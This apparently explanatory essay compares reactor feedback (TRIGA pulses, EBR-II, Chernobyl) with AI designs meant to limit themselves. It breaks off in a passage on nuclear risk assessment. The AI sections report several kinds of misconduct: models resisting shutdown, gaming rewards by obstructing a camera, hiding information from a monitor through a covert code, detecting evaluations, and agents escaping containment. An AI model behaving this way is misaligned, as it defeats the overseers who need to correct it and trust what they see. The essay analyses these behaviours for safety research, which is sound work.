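Engineers describe these effects with feedback coefficients, which measure how much reactivity changes when a condition, such as fuel temperature or the amount of steam in the coolant, increases by one unit. Negative coefficients slow a reactor down as it heats up, and positive ones speed it up.

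In an ordinary power reactor, the quickest effect comes from uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel. Its nuclei readily absorb neutrons moving at certain speeds, usually without splitting. In hotter fuel the nuclei vibrate faster, so they can capture neutrons over a wider range of speeds, and fewer neutrons remain to split uranium-235. Physicists call this widening Doppler broadening. It acts almost at once, because fission releases most of its heat inside the fuel.

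The water responds later, since the heat has to reach it first. Water becomes less dense as it warms, and far less dense when it boils, so neutrons meet fewer hydrogen nuclei and fewer of them slow down. Whether this lowers k depends on how much water the core contains. An "under-moderated" reactor has less water than would give the highest k, so k falls when some of the water boils away. An over-moderated reactor has more water than that amount. As the IAEA's *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics* explains, warming the water in such a reactor speeds up the reaction at first, and slows it only once the water has thinned past the point where k is highest. Designers make most water-moderated power reactors under-moderated.

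### A pulse that stops itself

The American company General Atomics developed the TRIGA, a small research reactor, in the 1950s, and about 60 went into operation around the world. Its fuel mixes uranium with zirconium hydride, so much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons is inside the fuel and heats up with it. Hydrogen atoms vibrating in the hot hydride can give energy back to slow neutrons. These neutrons, now faster, travel farther before uranium captures them, and more of them leave the fuel for good. In the version with stainless-steel cladding, this effect accounts for about 65% of the fuel's negative temperature coefficient, and Doppler broadening accounts for 15%.

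*Reactor Physics of Pulsing* (Ravnik, 2026) describes how operators use this. They make the reactor critical at about 100 watts with one special rod still fully inserted. Compressed air then shoots that rod out in about a tenth of a second, which takes the reactor well past prompt critical.

The IAEA reproduces the log of one such pulse from January 2003. The reactivity was $1.994, or almost twice β. In a TRIGA β is effectively 0.70%, so the reactivity was about 0.0140 and k was about 1.014. Each degree by which the fuel warms removes about 0.0001 of reactivity. A simple model, which ignores delayed neutrons and assumes that no heat leaves the fuel during the pulse, gives the following steps:

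- At the start, the reactivity exceeds β by about 0.0070. A prompt generation lasts 43 millionths of a second, so the power grows by a factor of e every 6.2 milliseconds.
- The power stops rising when the reactivity has fallen back to β. For that, the fuel has to warm by 0.0070/0.0001, or 70°C on average.
- The power is then at its highest, so the fuel keeps heating. By the time the pulse dies away, the fuel has warmed by another 70°C, and the reactivity is close to zero.

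The measurements fit the model well. At its fastest, the power grew by a factor of e in 6.4 milliseconds, and it peaked at 523 megawatts, about 2,000 times the steady power of a typical TRIGA. It stayed above half the peak for 21.7 milliseconds, close to the model's 21.6. The logged temperature peaked at 259°C, well above the core average because some parts of the core produce more heat than others. The whole pulse released only about 3.5 kilowatt-hours.

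The feedback ends the pulse but doesn't shut the reactor down. After a small pulse, the reactor remains critical at modest power. After a large one, it is subcritical, but the power would return as the fuel cooled. A timer therefore triggers a scram, a rapid insertion of the control rods, about five seconds after the pulse.

The fuel can survive pulses only up to a certain size. In the simple model, the peak power grows with the square of the reactivity above β, and the total heat grows in proportion to that excess. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion*, a safety analysis for this fuel, uses such a model to find the largest pulse that keeps the fuel below 1,100°C. Ravnik warns that if a pulse releases more energy than the design allows, the fuel's expansion and internal gas pressure can break it apart.

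### Losing the cooling at EBR-II

A reactor can also overheat if its cooling fails, even without an initial rise in k. On April 3, 1986, Argonne National Laboratory tested whether feedback could handle a cooling failure at Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho. The reactor produced about 20 megawatts of electricity. It ran on fast neutrons, without a moderator, and sat in a large pool of liquid sodium coolant.

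*Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) reports two tests, both from full power. In the loss-of-flow test, the staff bypassed the scrams that normally respond to falling flow, turned off the pumps and let them run down. This simulated a station-wide blackout, according to *ETTD*, Argonne National Laboratory's database of the experiments. In the other test, the staff stopped the flow of sodium that carried heat from the pool to the steam generators.

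As the core heated up, it expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died away. Argonne National Laboratory states that the temperature rose briefly in both tests and settled near normal operating levels within ten minutes. Neither test damaged the reactor.

The type of fuel helped. As a reactor's power falls, its fuel cools, which restores some of the reactivity that the hot fuel had removed. EBR-II's metal fuel conducted heat well and ran fairly cool, so going from full power to zero restored only about 30 cents of reactivity, or 30% of β. A rise of about 42°C in the temperature of the sodium entering the core could cancel that. Uranium oxide, the usual fuel in power plants, conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter. It restores more reactivity as it cools, so the coolant has to get hotter before the reaction stops. A strong fuel-temperature effect therefore helps when reactivity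 rises suddenly but can be a drawback when the cooling fails.

The researchers took precautions in case feedback wasn't enough to protect the reactor. In the loss-of-flow test, they kept a special scram that would have acted if the core got too hot, but they never needed it. They also cut the power to the motors that moved the control rods, because a rod moving out by accident could easily have overpowered the feedback. The test was the last of nineteen loss-of-flow tests without a normal scram. The series had begun eleven months earlier at 16.7% of full power, and the researchers compared predictions with measurements after each test.

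EBR-II protected itself against particular failures partly because its pumps slowed down gradually. The predicted worst-case temperature of the metal around the fuel was 802°C with pumps that took 95 seconds to stop, but 672°C with pumps that took 300 seconds.

### Why steam sped up Chernobyl's reactor

*The Integral Fast Reactor* (Till, 1987) contrasts these quiet shutdowns with the accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, 23 days later. The reactor there was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which cooling water flows up through tubes in a stack of graphite. The core was 7 meters high and almost 12 meters wide.

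In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction doesn't need the water for that. The water mainly carries off heat, but it also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer, so when the water boils, more neutrons reach the fuel and k rises. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and the effect a positive void coefficient.

The size of this effect depended on what else was in the core. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), losing all the water would have lowered the reactivity of a core with fresh fuel by about 2β. A fresh core contained many extra absorbers, which operators removed as the fuel burned up. In a core that had reached its normal mix of old and new fuel, the same loss would have raised reactivity by 4β to 5β. If the effect was roughly proportional to the water lost, turning a quarter of the water into steam would have been enough to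 make a critical reactor prompt critical.

The designers had expected the reactor to shut itself down after a major pipe break. In their analysis, the reactivity rose by 2β as the water boiled and then became negative. Calculations in 1980 and 1985 gave an increase of 5β instead.

In normal operation, the fuel's negative coefficient outweighed the effect of steam, so a small rise in power still corrected itself. Nobody had calculated whether this held below half power, and on the night of the accident it didn't. More power made more steam, which raised k and made the power grow even faster. Such growth is faster than exponential, like the growth of AI in the models where p is above 1.

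### The night of April 26, 1986

The staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 wanted to test whether a turbine spinning down after a power failure could briefly keep the coolant pumps running. They planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, a little over a fifth of full power. They began reducing power early on April 25, but that afternoon the grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at about half power until 23:10.

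At 00:28, while an operator was switching between two automatic control systems, the power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30 or less. Investigators never established why. Xenon, the absorber that had stalled the Hanford reactor, was building up because few neutrons remained at low power to destroy it. The operators had to pull out more control rods to raise the power again. By about 01:00 they had reached 200 megawatts and decided to run the test at that level.

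The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 fully inserted rods in the core. Engineers later calculated from saved data that the operators had left the equivalent of eight, in a reactor with 211 rods. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the figure was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators also thought of the limit mainly as a way to keep the power evenly spread, and didn't know that pulling out so many rods made the effect of steam stronger.

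The operators started two more pumps, at 01:03 and 01:07, so all eight were running. The strong flow left very little steam in the core, and the water was only about 3°C below boiling when it entered. A small rise in power could therefore produce a lot of new steam, especially near the bottom of the core.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the operators shut off steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed with the turbine, and over the next 35 seconds the flow through the core fell by 10–15%. The amount of steam grew, but a 1991 Soviet state commission report, reprinted by the IAEA, found no sign that the power rose during this time.

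At 01:23:40 the engineer at the reactor controls pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. The rods started moving down into the core, a movement that takes 18 seconds.

Most of the rods had graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully out, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose at the bottom of the core while the absorber was only beginning to enter at the top. Xenon in the middle had almost separated the upper and lower halves into two reactors, so the chain reaction could run away in the lower half alone.

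The button would have worked if more rods had already been partly inserted. According to later calculations, pressing it with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core would have cut reactivity strongly. With 15 rods, the legal minimum, it would have removed less than one β in the first six seconds. With seven, just below the number that night, it would have added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

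Alarms for high power and rapid growth went off three seconds after the engineer pressed the button. Calculations suggest power rose to several tens of times its starting level within about five seconds. Some of the fuel broke up and boiled the water around it, and the steam spread the surge through the core. Tubes burst, and the pressure lifted the plate above the reactor and jammed the rods about halfway down. Two workers died from the explosion that night, and 28 more died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

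### From operator error to design

In August 1986, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff had caused the accident. They didn't mention the flaw in the rods. The IAEA's advisory group based its first report, INSAG-1, on their account. According to Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear professionals in the West also stressed human error while assuring the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

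INSAG-7 withdrew several of the charges. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts or running all eight pumps. The chief engineer had approved disconnecting the emergency cooling, which he was allowed to do.

The operators had also blocked an automatic scram that would have acted when the turbine stopped. The procedures required them to block it at low power. It would have sent the same rods into the same core, and INSAG-7 concluded that it might only have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, whereas INSAG-1 had stated that it would have saved the reactor.

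Engineers had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983, during startup tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 itself. They suggested several remedies, but nobody carried them out before the accident. The advisory group therefore wanted more emphasis on the design, but INSAG-7 still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged." The operators had run the reactor with too few rods inserted, and had changed the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power.

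The trigger remains in dispute. The Soviet commission thought that pressing the button started the accident. The institute that designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, and suspected another cause, such as failing pumps. It had an obvious interest in that answer, but the calculations were sensitive to their assumptions. In one study, varying the assumed starting distribution of power by up to 20% changed the calculated power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times its initial level.

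In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed another part of the account, denying that the high flow had made water boil from the very bottom of the core. The advisory group thought it mattered little which weakness finally triggered the accident, since a pump failure or a burst tube could have set off almost the same one. That seems right for judging the design.

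### What engineers changed

Soviet engineers modified the remaining RBMKs. The table combines the changes they reported to the IAEA with those in the commission's report.

| Feature | Unit 4 in 1986 | Modified reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fixed absorbers | 1 | 80–90 |
| Share of uranium-235 in new fuel | 2% | 2.4% |
| Minimum rods in the core (equivalent) | 15 | 30 |
| Time to insert the ordinary rods | 18 s | 12 s |
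| Separate fast shutdown system | none | 24 rods, which remove over 2β in under 2.5 s |
| Lowest power for steady operation | no limit | 700 megawatts |

With more absorbers in the core, the water absorbs a smaller share of the neutrons, so boiling it away adds less reactivity. The richer fuel makes up for the neutrons that the new absorbers absorb. This only works if operators don't leave the fuel in the reactor for longer, because plutonium would build up and make the void coefficient more positive again. Engineers also redesigned the control rods so that they no longer leave a column of water at the bottom.

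The modifications reduced the positive void coefficient but did not necessarily eliminate it. Engineers sized the fast shutdown system to insert 2β of negative reactivity, enough to overcome the feedback even if the reactor lost all its cooling water. The system also acts much faster than the one at Unit 4.

### Whether 0.65% separates a reactor from an explosion

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that a reactor explodes if it goes 0.65% further. That figure is the right distance to prompt critical, but what happens at that point depends on the reactor.

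How quickly the operator adds reactivity also matters. Bringing a TRIGA from almost zero power to 1,000 kilowatts takes about $2.50 of reactivity, or 1.75%. If the operator adds it gradually, the warming fuel cancels each addition and k stays close to 1, but adding it all at once makes the reactor pulse.

Researchers in Idaho deliberately pushed several small reactor cores to failure in a program called SPERT. The table compares sudden additions of reactivity in some of those cores with TRIGA pulses, using figures the IAEA collected. The values of k are based on a β of 0.70% throughout.

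| Core | Reactivity added | k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIGA, the pulse described above | $1.99 | 1.014 | fuel peaked at 259°C |
| SPERT, aluminum-uranium plates | $2.40 | 1.017 | damaged fuel plates |
| SPERT, uranium oxide in steel | $2.70 | 1.019 | two fuel elements ruptured, 140–150 bent |
| SPERT, aluminum-uranium plates | $3.60 | 1.026 | violent destruction of the core |
| TRIGA, routine large pulse | $4.00 | 1.029 | no damage |

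Every core in the table went past prompt critical by at least 0.65%, and most did not explode. The largest pulse did no harm, while a smaller one destroyed a core. Past prompt critical, power can double in a few milliseconds, so feedback that depends on heat reaching the water may come too late. Stone, Sleeper and colleagues (1959), in *Transient Behavior of TRIGA, a Zirconium-Hydride, Water-Moderated Reactor*, found that the warming of the fuel, rather than the formation of steam, mainly limited the TRIGA's power. The fuel also has to survive the heat released before feedback ends the pulse.

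In an RBMK, boiling water could add several times more reactivity than 0.65%, and at Chernobyl the shutdown rods added some too. The operators did not have to raise k that far themselves, so the 0.65% figure understates the danger. The heads of three Soviet nuclear institutes agreed that the accident ended in a runaway driven by prompt neutrons.

Yudkowsky and Soares do mention feedback when they write that Fermi needed to understand his pile well enough to under-moderate it, so that it would slow down if it overheated. This is better support for their broader argument about understanding than the 0.65% figure is. Like Fermi, the RBMK's designers knew about delayed neutrons and prompt criticality, but they were wrong about how steam would affect the reaction.

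## AI designs meant to limit themselves

The fuel in a TRIGA reactor ends a pulse within milliseconds, before any operator could respond, because reactivity falls as the fuel heats up. An AI system would have a similar negative coefficient if any increase in its dangerous behavior caused effects that reduced that behavior, even when nobody noticed. Most AI safeguards are more like a scram, the emergency shutdown of a reactor. For example, a monitor that reads an AI agent's messages and cuts off its access after a suspicious one protects people only if it recognizes the danger and acts in time.

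Most designs for self-limiting AI impose fixed limits. These work without anyone having to detect a problem, but they don't tighten as the system becomes more dangerous, so they aren't equivalent to a reactor's negative feedback coefficient. For example, an AI system on a computer with no network connection can't send emails, whether or not anyone is watching. A reactor designer sets a similar limit by loading too little fuel for the core ever to become prompt critical.

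In a list of reasons why alignment is hard, MIRI describes very powerful AI systems as "not passively safe" and compares them to nuclear cores that melt down unless people actively maintain certain properties. Some reactors need less active protection. EBR-II, for example, settled at a safe temperature without its pumps. Researchers have proposed several AI designs that would also need less active protection.

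### Satisficers and quantilizers

An AI system that picks the action that scores highest on some measure can do great harm if the measure leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A satisficer instead accepts any action that scores above a threshold. If its task is to earn $10,000, it has no reason to prefer a plan that earns $10 billion.

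A satisficer has no reason to reject that plan either. It might even build a maximizer, since that is a very effective way to reach the threshold. A modest target can also justify drastic steps if the system is meant to be nearly certain of reaching it. For example, it could slightly raise its chance of earning the $10,000 by making sure nobody can switch it off.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a safer way to settle for less than the maximum score. It starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the situation, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random according to the original weights.

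With q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the top 1% of ordinary behavior. Each action in that group becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behavior

as long as harm is never negative. If a person would cause a disaster in one of every million attempts, this quantilizer would cause one in at most one of every 10,000. A maximizer would cause one every time if the disastrous action happened to score highest. MIRI adds that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

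This design does not require anyone to identify the disastrous action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even if nobody knows whether any particular apple is good. But the design depends on a trustworthy base distribution, which corresponds to the heap, and it is unclear where one would come from. A model of human behavior may be least accurate about rare and dangerous actions, because it has few examples of them.

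The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices, and Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, and a person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking each. Ordinary behavior then leads to disaster once in a billion attempts. A system that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 can make each step 100 times as likely, raising the chance of disaster a millionfold to one in a thousand. Quantilizing once over complete plans restores the original bound, but the system then can't quantilize again when circumstances change.

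The same arithmetic limits the benefits. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster, one in a billion is a breakthrough, and both score very well:

| q | Highest chance of disaster | Highest chance of breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behavior) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

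To find very rare breakthroughs, developers would have to make q so small that it gave no protection against more common disasters. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well. Seizing control of resources also has to be rare in the base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in a mathematical analysis of why systems that can pursue many goals tend to favor actions that keep their options open.

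Developers already use a looser version of this restraint. When they train language models on human feedback, they penalize the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior, as a comment on *explained simply quantilizers* points out.

### Penalties on side effects

Developers could also subtract points for changes a system makes to the world beyond its task. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box. The direct route would break a vase, and a detour would lose the robot 1 point. If the penalty for breaking the vase is 5, the direct route scores 5 and the detour scores 9, so the robot takes the detour. If the penalty is 0.5, the direct route scores 9.5 and the robot breaks the vase.

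Penalizing a robot for its effect on the world resembles a reactor's negative coefficient, because a bigger effect brings a bigger penalty. But the penalty has to track what people care about, and developers have to choose a baseline for measuring the effect. If the baseline is a world in which the robot did nothing, a robot that earned its points by curing a patient could then reduce its penalty by making the patient ill again. A heavy penalty also prevents useful work, since curing a disease changes the world far more than breaking a vase does.

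### Short horizons

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns rewards. It usually gives an action credit for later rewards too, so an AI agent can learn to spend several steps preparing to cheat. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method that removes this incentive by rewarding each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, regardless of what actually happens afterward.

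In one test of MONA, an agent on a simple grid had to push a block into a hole monitored by a camera. The task ended once the camera detected a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to push a block in front of the camera so that it could score twice. With MONA, the second score couldn't reinforce the earlier decision to obstruct the camera, and the agent learned to do the task properly. The method is passive in that it prevented the cheating without anyone having to detect it.

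MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that contains the expected answers to a test. Multi-step cheating also returned in one experiment when approval depended on an action's results instead of on whether the action looked sensible.

The overseer in the camera task was also unrealistically good. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with one that had learned from examples:

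| Training | Agent cheated | Agent behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The last result is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe, because the agent had little chance to learn to cheat. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and it usually failed to finish the task.

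Even a good overseer will turn down some excellent ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would rarely if ever find such a move, since the overseer wouldn't have approved it. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, because they consider the risks of those systems limited, but they want researchers to study it before AI becomes far more capable than people. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more skeptical of making agents optimize less strongly in general, because it expects the loss of performance to be too large to justify.

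### Indifference to shutdown

An AI agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. One proposed remedy is to compensate the agent for shutting down. Suppose it expects 10 points if it keeps running and none if someone presses the off switch. It would give up almost 10 points to disable the switch. If developers instead award it 10 points for shutting down, it gains nothing by disabling the switch or by provoking someone to press it.

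If shutdown would lose the agent 10 points, the compensation must be exactly 10. With 9, the agent still resists shutdown, and with 11, it tries to get people to shut it down. Even exact compensation gives the agent no reason to keep the switch working, so it might remove one of the switch's parts to gain a tenth of a point elsewhere. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without actively seeking shutdown.

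Today's AI models aren't reliably indifferent to being shut down. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks.

### An AI that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and co-president of the nonprofit LawZero, wants to build an AI that has no goals and so no reason to resist being shut down. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It could check the plans of other AI systems. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software update (*AI Safety*, 2026), the Scientist AI could estimate the chance of harm, and separate code would block the update if that chance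 was too high.

Two features of the Scientist AI's training are meant to keep it from developing goals. First, software labels most of the training text as claims that someone made, so the system learns from "a politician wrote that the policy works" instead of "the policy works." It then has to explain why people say things instead of learning to imitate them. Second, developers never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. An election forecaster rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to sway voters. The Scientist AI trains on a fixed set of data, so it can't gain reward during training by influencing events.

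The 2025 proposal includes a candidate for a true negative coefficient. The training has a single best solution, the probabilities that follow from the data and the system's starting assumptions. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer as well as more accurate. They expect AI agents to become less safe with more computing power, because it makes more dangerous plans possible.

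The 2026 paper addresses the danger that training might produce a harmful system before it gets close to the best solution. It proves that

chance of a dangerous system ≤ dangerous share × training factor

The dangerous share is the largest fraction of dangerous systems among untrained, randomly generated ones with similar errors overall. The training factor is the most that training can multiply that fraction by. If the dangerous share were one in a billion and the training factor were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous system would be at most one in a million.

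The theorem's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that the dangerous share is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Scientist AI screens a mental health chatbot's messages, and serious harm requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of systems made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. As they point out, the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors often share a cause, and if a single mistaken belief about mental health led to all 10,000, the share could be close to 1%.

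Nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Experiments could show that dangerous systems are too common, but experiments alone couldn't show that they are rare enough. The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that developers build around the predictor. The last of these matters because a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking what to do next, doing it, reporting the result and asking again.

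LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of the predictor, but customers who want an AI to do their work would still have to give something up or accept an agent that the proof doesn't cover. The case is theoretical so far. LawZero's research page lists no trained Scientist AI, although according to LawZero (2026), the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources in July for training and evaluating the system's main components.

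### Why these limits are weaker than physics

The main objection to treating any of these designs as the equivalent of a reactor's negative temperature coefficient is that physics doesn't fix an AI system's restraints. Uranium fuel absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, and the chain reaction can't change that. An AI system's restraints come from its training, its instructions or the code around it. People can change all of these, and a capable system might change some of them itself or look for a way around them.

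Restraint that a model learns in training may not survive further training. Developers keep training models for new tasks, which can change unrelated behavior, as it did when researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code. MIRI expects that rapid gains in capability will break many safety properties at about the same time. Other safety properties might already have failed by the time anyone noticed the first failure.

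Restraints also make a system less useful. A company that finds its quantilizer too weak can easily lower q, whereas a reactor operator can't turn off Doppler broadening to get more power. If the company keeps its system weak, a competitor may build a stronger one. MIRI remarks that a sponge is very passively safe, but building a sponge doesn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous.

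The contrast with physics is not that sharp, because reactor designers choose what goes into a core, and the RBMK's void coefficient went from negative to positive as the fuel aged. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that AI developers would have even more choice if they understood their systems better. MONA suggests that developers can already use some of this freedom, since its protection depends on how they assign rewards and not on whether they understand the model's inner workings. But the method only removes a reason to cheat, so a model that learned to cheat in some other way might continue.

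Some limits on AI are physical. If an AI system makes ten times as many copies of itself on a fixed set of chips, each copy runs at about a tenth of the speed. This slowdown acts as negative feedback even if nobody detects the copying. It limits how much the copies can do in total, but it doesn't prevent them from doing harm. More efficient software or access to other people's computers would relax the limit.

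### When greater capability weakens a restraint

AI may also have positive coefficients, meaning that growing capability weakens the restraints on dangerous behavior. One possible example is training a model against a detector, a tool that flags bad behavior. The training penalizes the model whenever the detector flags something. The model can avoid the penalty by either dropping the bad behavior or hiding it, and a more capable model has more ways to hide it.

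Suppose a model has 100 bad habits and a detector recognizes 90 of them. Even if training removes all 90 and adds no new ones, the ten that remain are those the detector misses. The model has improved, but the detector now finds nothing wrong, so developers may conclude that the model is safe.

An experiment in *MONA* shows how a model can get past a detector. A language model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject each one using only the summary. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided the penalties but scored better than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for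 some nationalities than for others, which the model trained with MONA did not learn to do.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code that a monitor doesn't catch, even when nobody has suggested one to the model. It isn't clear evidence that the penalty taught the model to hide nationality. In one run Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned points for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training.

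Training may be another positive coefficient. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment or tried to avoid detection, Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that reinforcement learning makes models search for actions that earn rewards, and that larger models trained for longer get better at this search, including at finding actions that earn rewards in ways nobody intended. Bengio offers this as a hypothesis about what caused the incidents, and expects such behavior to become more severe unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

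More capable models may also become better at recognizing when people are testing them. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models detected evaluations and behaved differently as a result. In a LawZero experiment, researchers disturbed language models' internal activity during one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. Every model they tested could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained. The experiment doesn't show that any model uses such clues to mislead people.

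A restraint could hold in every model that developers have tested and fail in a stronger one, much as the RBMK reactor corrected small rises in power at normal output but not at the low power of the Chernobyl test. Developers can get some warning by keeping one detector out of training, so that no model is rewarded for evading it. But if they respond to the faults it finds by retraining the model until it finds none, they are training against that detector too.

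## How nuclear engineers calculate the chance of an accident

Negative feedback can end a chain reaction, but in most power plants it can't remove the heat the fuel keeps producing. Removing it takes water, pumps and usually electricity. Engineers use the failure rates of a plant's parts to calculate how often all of the cooling would fail, because serious accidents are too rare for them to measure this directly. In the early decades of nuclear power nobody could do this convincingly, and regulators relied on engineers' judgment about which accidents a plant had to survive.

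### Designing for a fixed list of accidents

That older approach, which regulators still use, is called deterministic analysis. Engineers list severe accidents and must show that the plant would survive each one, however unlikely it is. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American list includes a major break in the cooling system, a control rod shooting out of the core and the sudden stop of a main coolant pump. Engineers consider probability only when deciding what belongs on the list. For example, they include the loss of outside power but not a meteor strike, which they don't consider credible.

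Engineers also use defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that no single failure can harm the public. They design and operate the reactor carefully to prevent faults, and they install emergency systems to shut it down and cool it if a fault happens anyway. A strong, sealed containment building holds in radioactive material if the fuel melts. Distance from towns and evacuation plans protect people if the building leaks.

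In the late 1940s, distance did much of the work. A committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed that nobody should live closer to a reactor than

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The rule required 5 miles for the 250-megawatt B reactor at Hanford, and would require more than 17 for a modern reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat. The committee argued that it had to be this cautious because it knew so little, but the rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, one of the most isolated sites available.

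Engineers can use deterministic analysis to check whether a plant passes, but not to measure how safe it is, work out which of two acceptable plants is safer, or decide whether an extra pump would do more good than an extra generator. A plant that survives every accident on the list might also fail through a combination of smaller faults that isn't on it.

### Losing outside power: a worked example

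Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) finds combinations of failures that could cause an accident and estimates how often they would occur. Analysts choose an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and use an event tree to follow what could happen next. The tree splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails.

Take a simplified plant with two backup diesel generators, either of which can power the cooling system alone. Its event tree for a loss of outside power has these steps:

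- Outside power fails. Johnson and Ma (2024), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update*, put the American average at 0.0236 times per year of reactor operation, or about once in 42 years. The control rods drop in and stop the chain reaction. (A full analysis would also follow the branch in which they don't.)
- The diesels either supply power or fail. If at least one works, the core is safe. If both fail, the plant is in a "station blackout."
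- A pump driven by steam from the reactor's leftover heat either starts or fails. It needs only batteries for its controls. If it fails, the example assumes that the core is damaged.
- If the pump works, the staff have until the batteries run out to restore power. If they are too late, the core overheats.

To find the chance that both diesels fail, analysts draw a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to its possible causes. An "and" gate means every cause below it must occur, and an "or" gate means any one is enough. The plant has no backup power if diesel A *and* diesel B are each unavailable, *or* if one shared cause disables both (a common-cause failure). Each diesel is unavailable if it breaks down *or* is out for maintenance.

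Suppose each diesel has a 3% chance of breaking down during the 24 hours in which the plant might need it, and a 1% chance of being out for maintenance. The rules forbid servicing both at once. Suppose also that the chance of a shared failure is 0.15%. Then the chance that neither diesel works is

(0.03 × 0.03) + (2 × 0.03 × 0.01) + 0.0015 = 0.003

These inputs are illustrative, but the total is realistic. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) gives an average of 0.00297 for American plants that need one of two backup generators.

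The example therefore has 0.0236 × 0.003 = 0.000071 blackouts per year, or about one in 14,000 reactor-years. Now suppose that the steam-driven pump fails 5% of the time and that the staff restore power too late 20% of the time. The chance that a blackout damages the core is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.2) = 0.24, which gives

0.0236 × 0.003 × 0.24 = 0.000017 per year

That is about one core damage accident in 59,000 reactor-years. The table divides it according to how the diesels fail:

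| How backup power fails | Chance | Core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Both diesels break down | 0.0009 | 5.1 |
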